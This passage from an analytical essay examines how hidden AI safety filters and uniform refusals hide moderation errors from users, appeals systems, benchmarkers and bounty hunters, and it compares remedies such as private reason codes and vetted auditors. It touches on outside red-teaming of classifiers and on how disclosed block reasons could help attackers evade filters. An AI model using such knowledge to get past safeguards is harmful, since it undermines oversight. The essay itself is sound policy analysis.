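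User reports can also reveal a problem that the provider's own measurements understate. *FLAME* (2025) found that, after a moderation system for chatbots was launched, users reported false positives in about 1.8 times as many chat sessions as the measured error rate suggested. That rate was per message, but one mistaken block can spoil a whole conversation. If errors were independent, an error rate of 1 per cent per message would lead to at least one mistake in about 4.9 per cent of five-message conversations.

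Users can't report a mistaken block they don't notice. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) describes a Codex user who noticed in February 2026 that the tool had become slower and felt different. The user switched on detailed logs and found that an older model, GPT-5.2, was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* page, the company may reroute requests this way if its automated checks mistake them for suspicious cybersecurity work, though the post doesn't establish that this was the reason. OpenAI planned to add notices about such rerouting, according to a statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. Until then, users who didn't check the logs were unlikely to notice a mistake and report it.

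In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper on posts removed from online platforms, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) show how much a provider can conclude from complaints. When a platform grants an appeal on the original evidence, it admits a mistake, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. If a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals, at least 4.7 per cent of them were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of no more than 3 per cent would have missed its target, unless more than 36 per cent of the reversals were mistakes.

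Successful appeals give a minimum number of mistaken blocks, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative. But a small number of appeals is not evidence that mistakes are rare. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 requests, each from a different user, and 10 per cent of those users appeal successfully when they know about the block. The provider learns of 100 mistakes. If it hides the blocks and only 1 per cent appeal successfully, it learns of 10. The filter makes as many mistakes as before, but a manager who relied on appeals would think they had fallen by 90 per cent.

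### Outside testers and bounty hunters

When Anthropic announced the hidden safeguard in Fable 5, critics feared that it would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model, as Understanding AI reported. Suppose a researcher finds that a model solves 76 per cent of a set of coding tasks. The score would be the same whether that is the model's real ability or it normally solves 80 per cent and a hidden safeguard reduces the rate to 60 per cent on a fifth of the tasks.

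Uniform refusals cause a similar problem for bounty hunters, whom companies pay to report weaknesses. The model may refuse a request that got past the filter. This is a weakness in the filter, and it would matter if the provider changed the model, but the bounty hunter sees an ordinary refusal and has nothing to report. Even if they knew the filter had missed the request, a bounty that pays only for harmful answers would not reward the finding.

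Testers can learn much more when they know what a filter decided. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audited AutoMod, a chat filter on the streaming site Twitch, by comparing its decisions with labelled examples and examining the mistakes. In the set that produced most of the false positives, nearly 73 per cent of the wrongly flagged messages contained profanity, which suggests that AutoMod relied too heavily on swear words. Testers can't make this kind of diagnosis if they can't tell a filter's blocks from a model's refusals.

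### Counting errors without helping attackers

A provider can recover some of the lost information without adding a reason to each refusal. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Remedy | Does it keep the reason from attackers? | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Private reason codes | Yes, while the logs stay secret | In production use; no test of their effect on attackers |
| Reference numbers on refusals | Yes, if every unanswered request gets one and appeals don't reveal the cause | No known test |
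| Access for vetted auditors | Mostly, if they publish only totals | Outside attack tests exist; no known test of access to refusal logs |
| Delayed disclosure | Only until publication | No known test |

Private reason codes are the obvious first remedy, because they leave the reply to the user unchanged and the other remedies depend on having a record. Uber's system logs every decision with the version of the policy that produced it. With such a log, a provider could count blocks and model refusals separately even if they looked alike to users, though everyone else would still have to trust the provider's figures.

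If the service attached a random reference number to each refusal, a user could ask for a review without first learning the reason, and staff could use the number to find the private record. Model refusals and technical errors would need numbers too, because otherwise having a number would reveal that a guardrail had blocked the request. When an appeal succeeds, staff might say only that they have corrected the problem, because admitting that the filter made a mistake would tell an attacker that the filter was responsible. An attacker could also use appeals to probe the system, but human review is slow and the provider can limit appeals per account.

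Vetted auditors could address the masking problem directly by reading the private codes, choosing their own samples and sending the same requests to a different model. Their independence matters because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, a platform's own reviewers usually share the rulebook, training and tools of the system they check, and so may share its mistakes. Auditors could also insist that the provider set its target error rate before seeing the results. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish an indicator of accuracy, but it doesn't define accuracy or require a target set in advance.

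Outside organisations already attack Anthropic's classifiers to test them. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for testing various versions. Auditing the records of live traffic carries a greater risk to privacy. An auditor could also leak the reasons for blocks, or publish findings detailed enough for attackers to work them out.

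With delayed disclosure, a provider would publish reasons or error counts after replacing the filter they describe. Outsiders could then check the provider's earlier claims. But developers may train the new filter on much the same data as the old one, so old reasons could still help an attacker. Monthly totals for each layer would reveal less than reasons for individual blocks. Either would come too late for a user with an urgent request.
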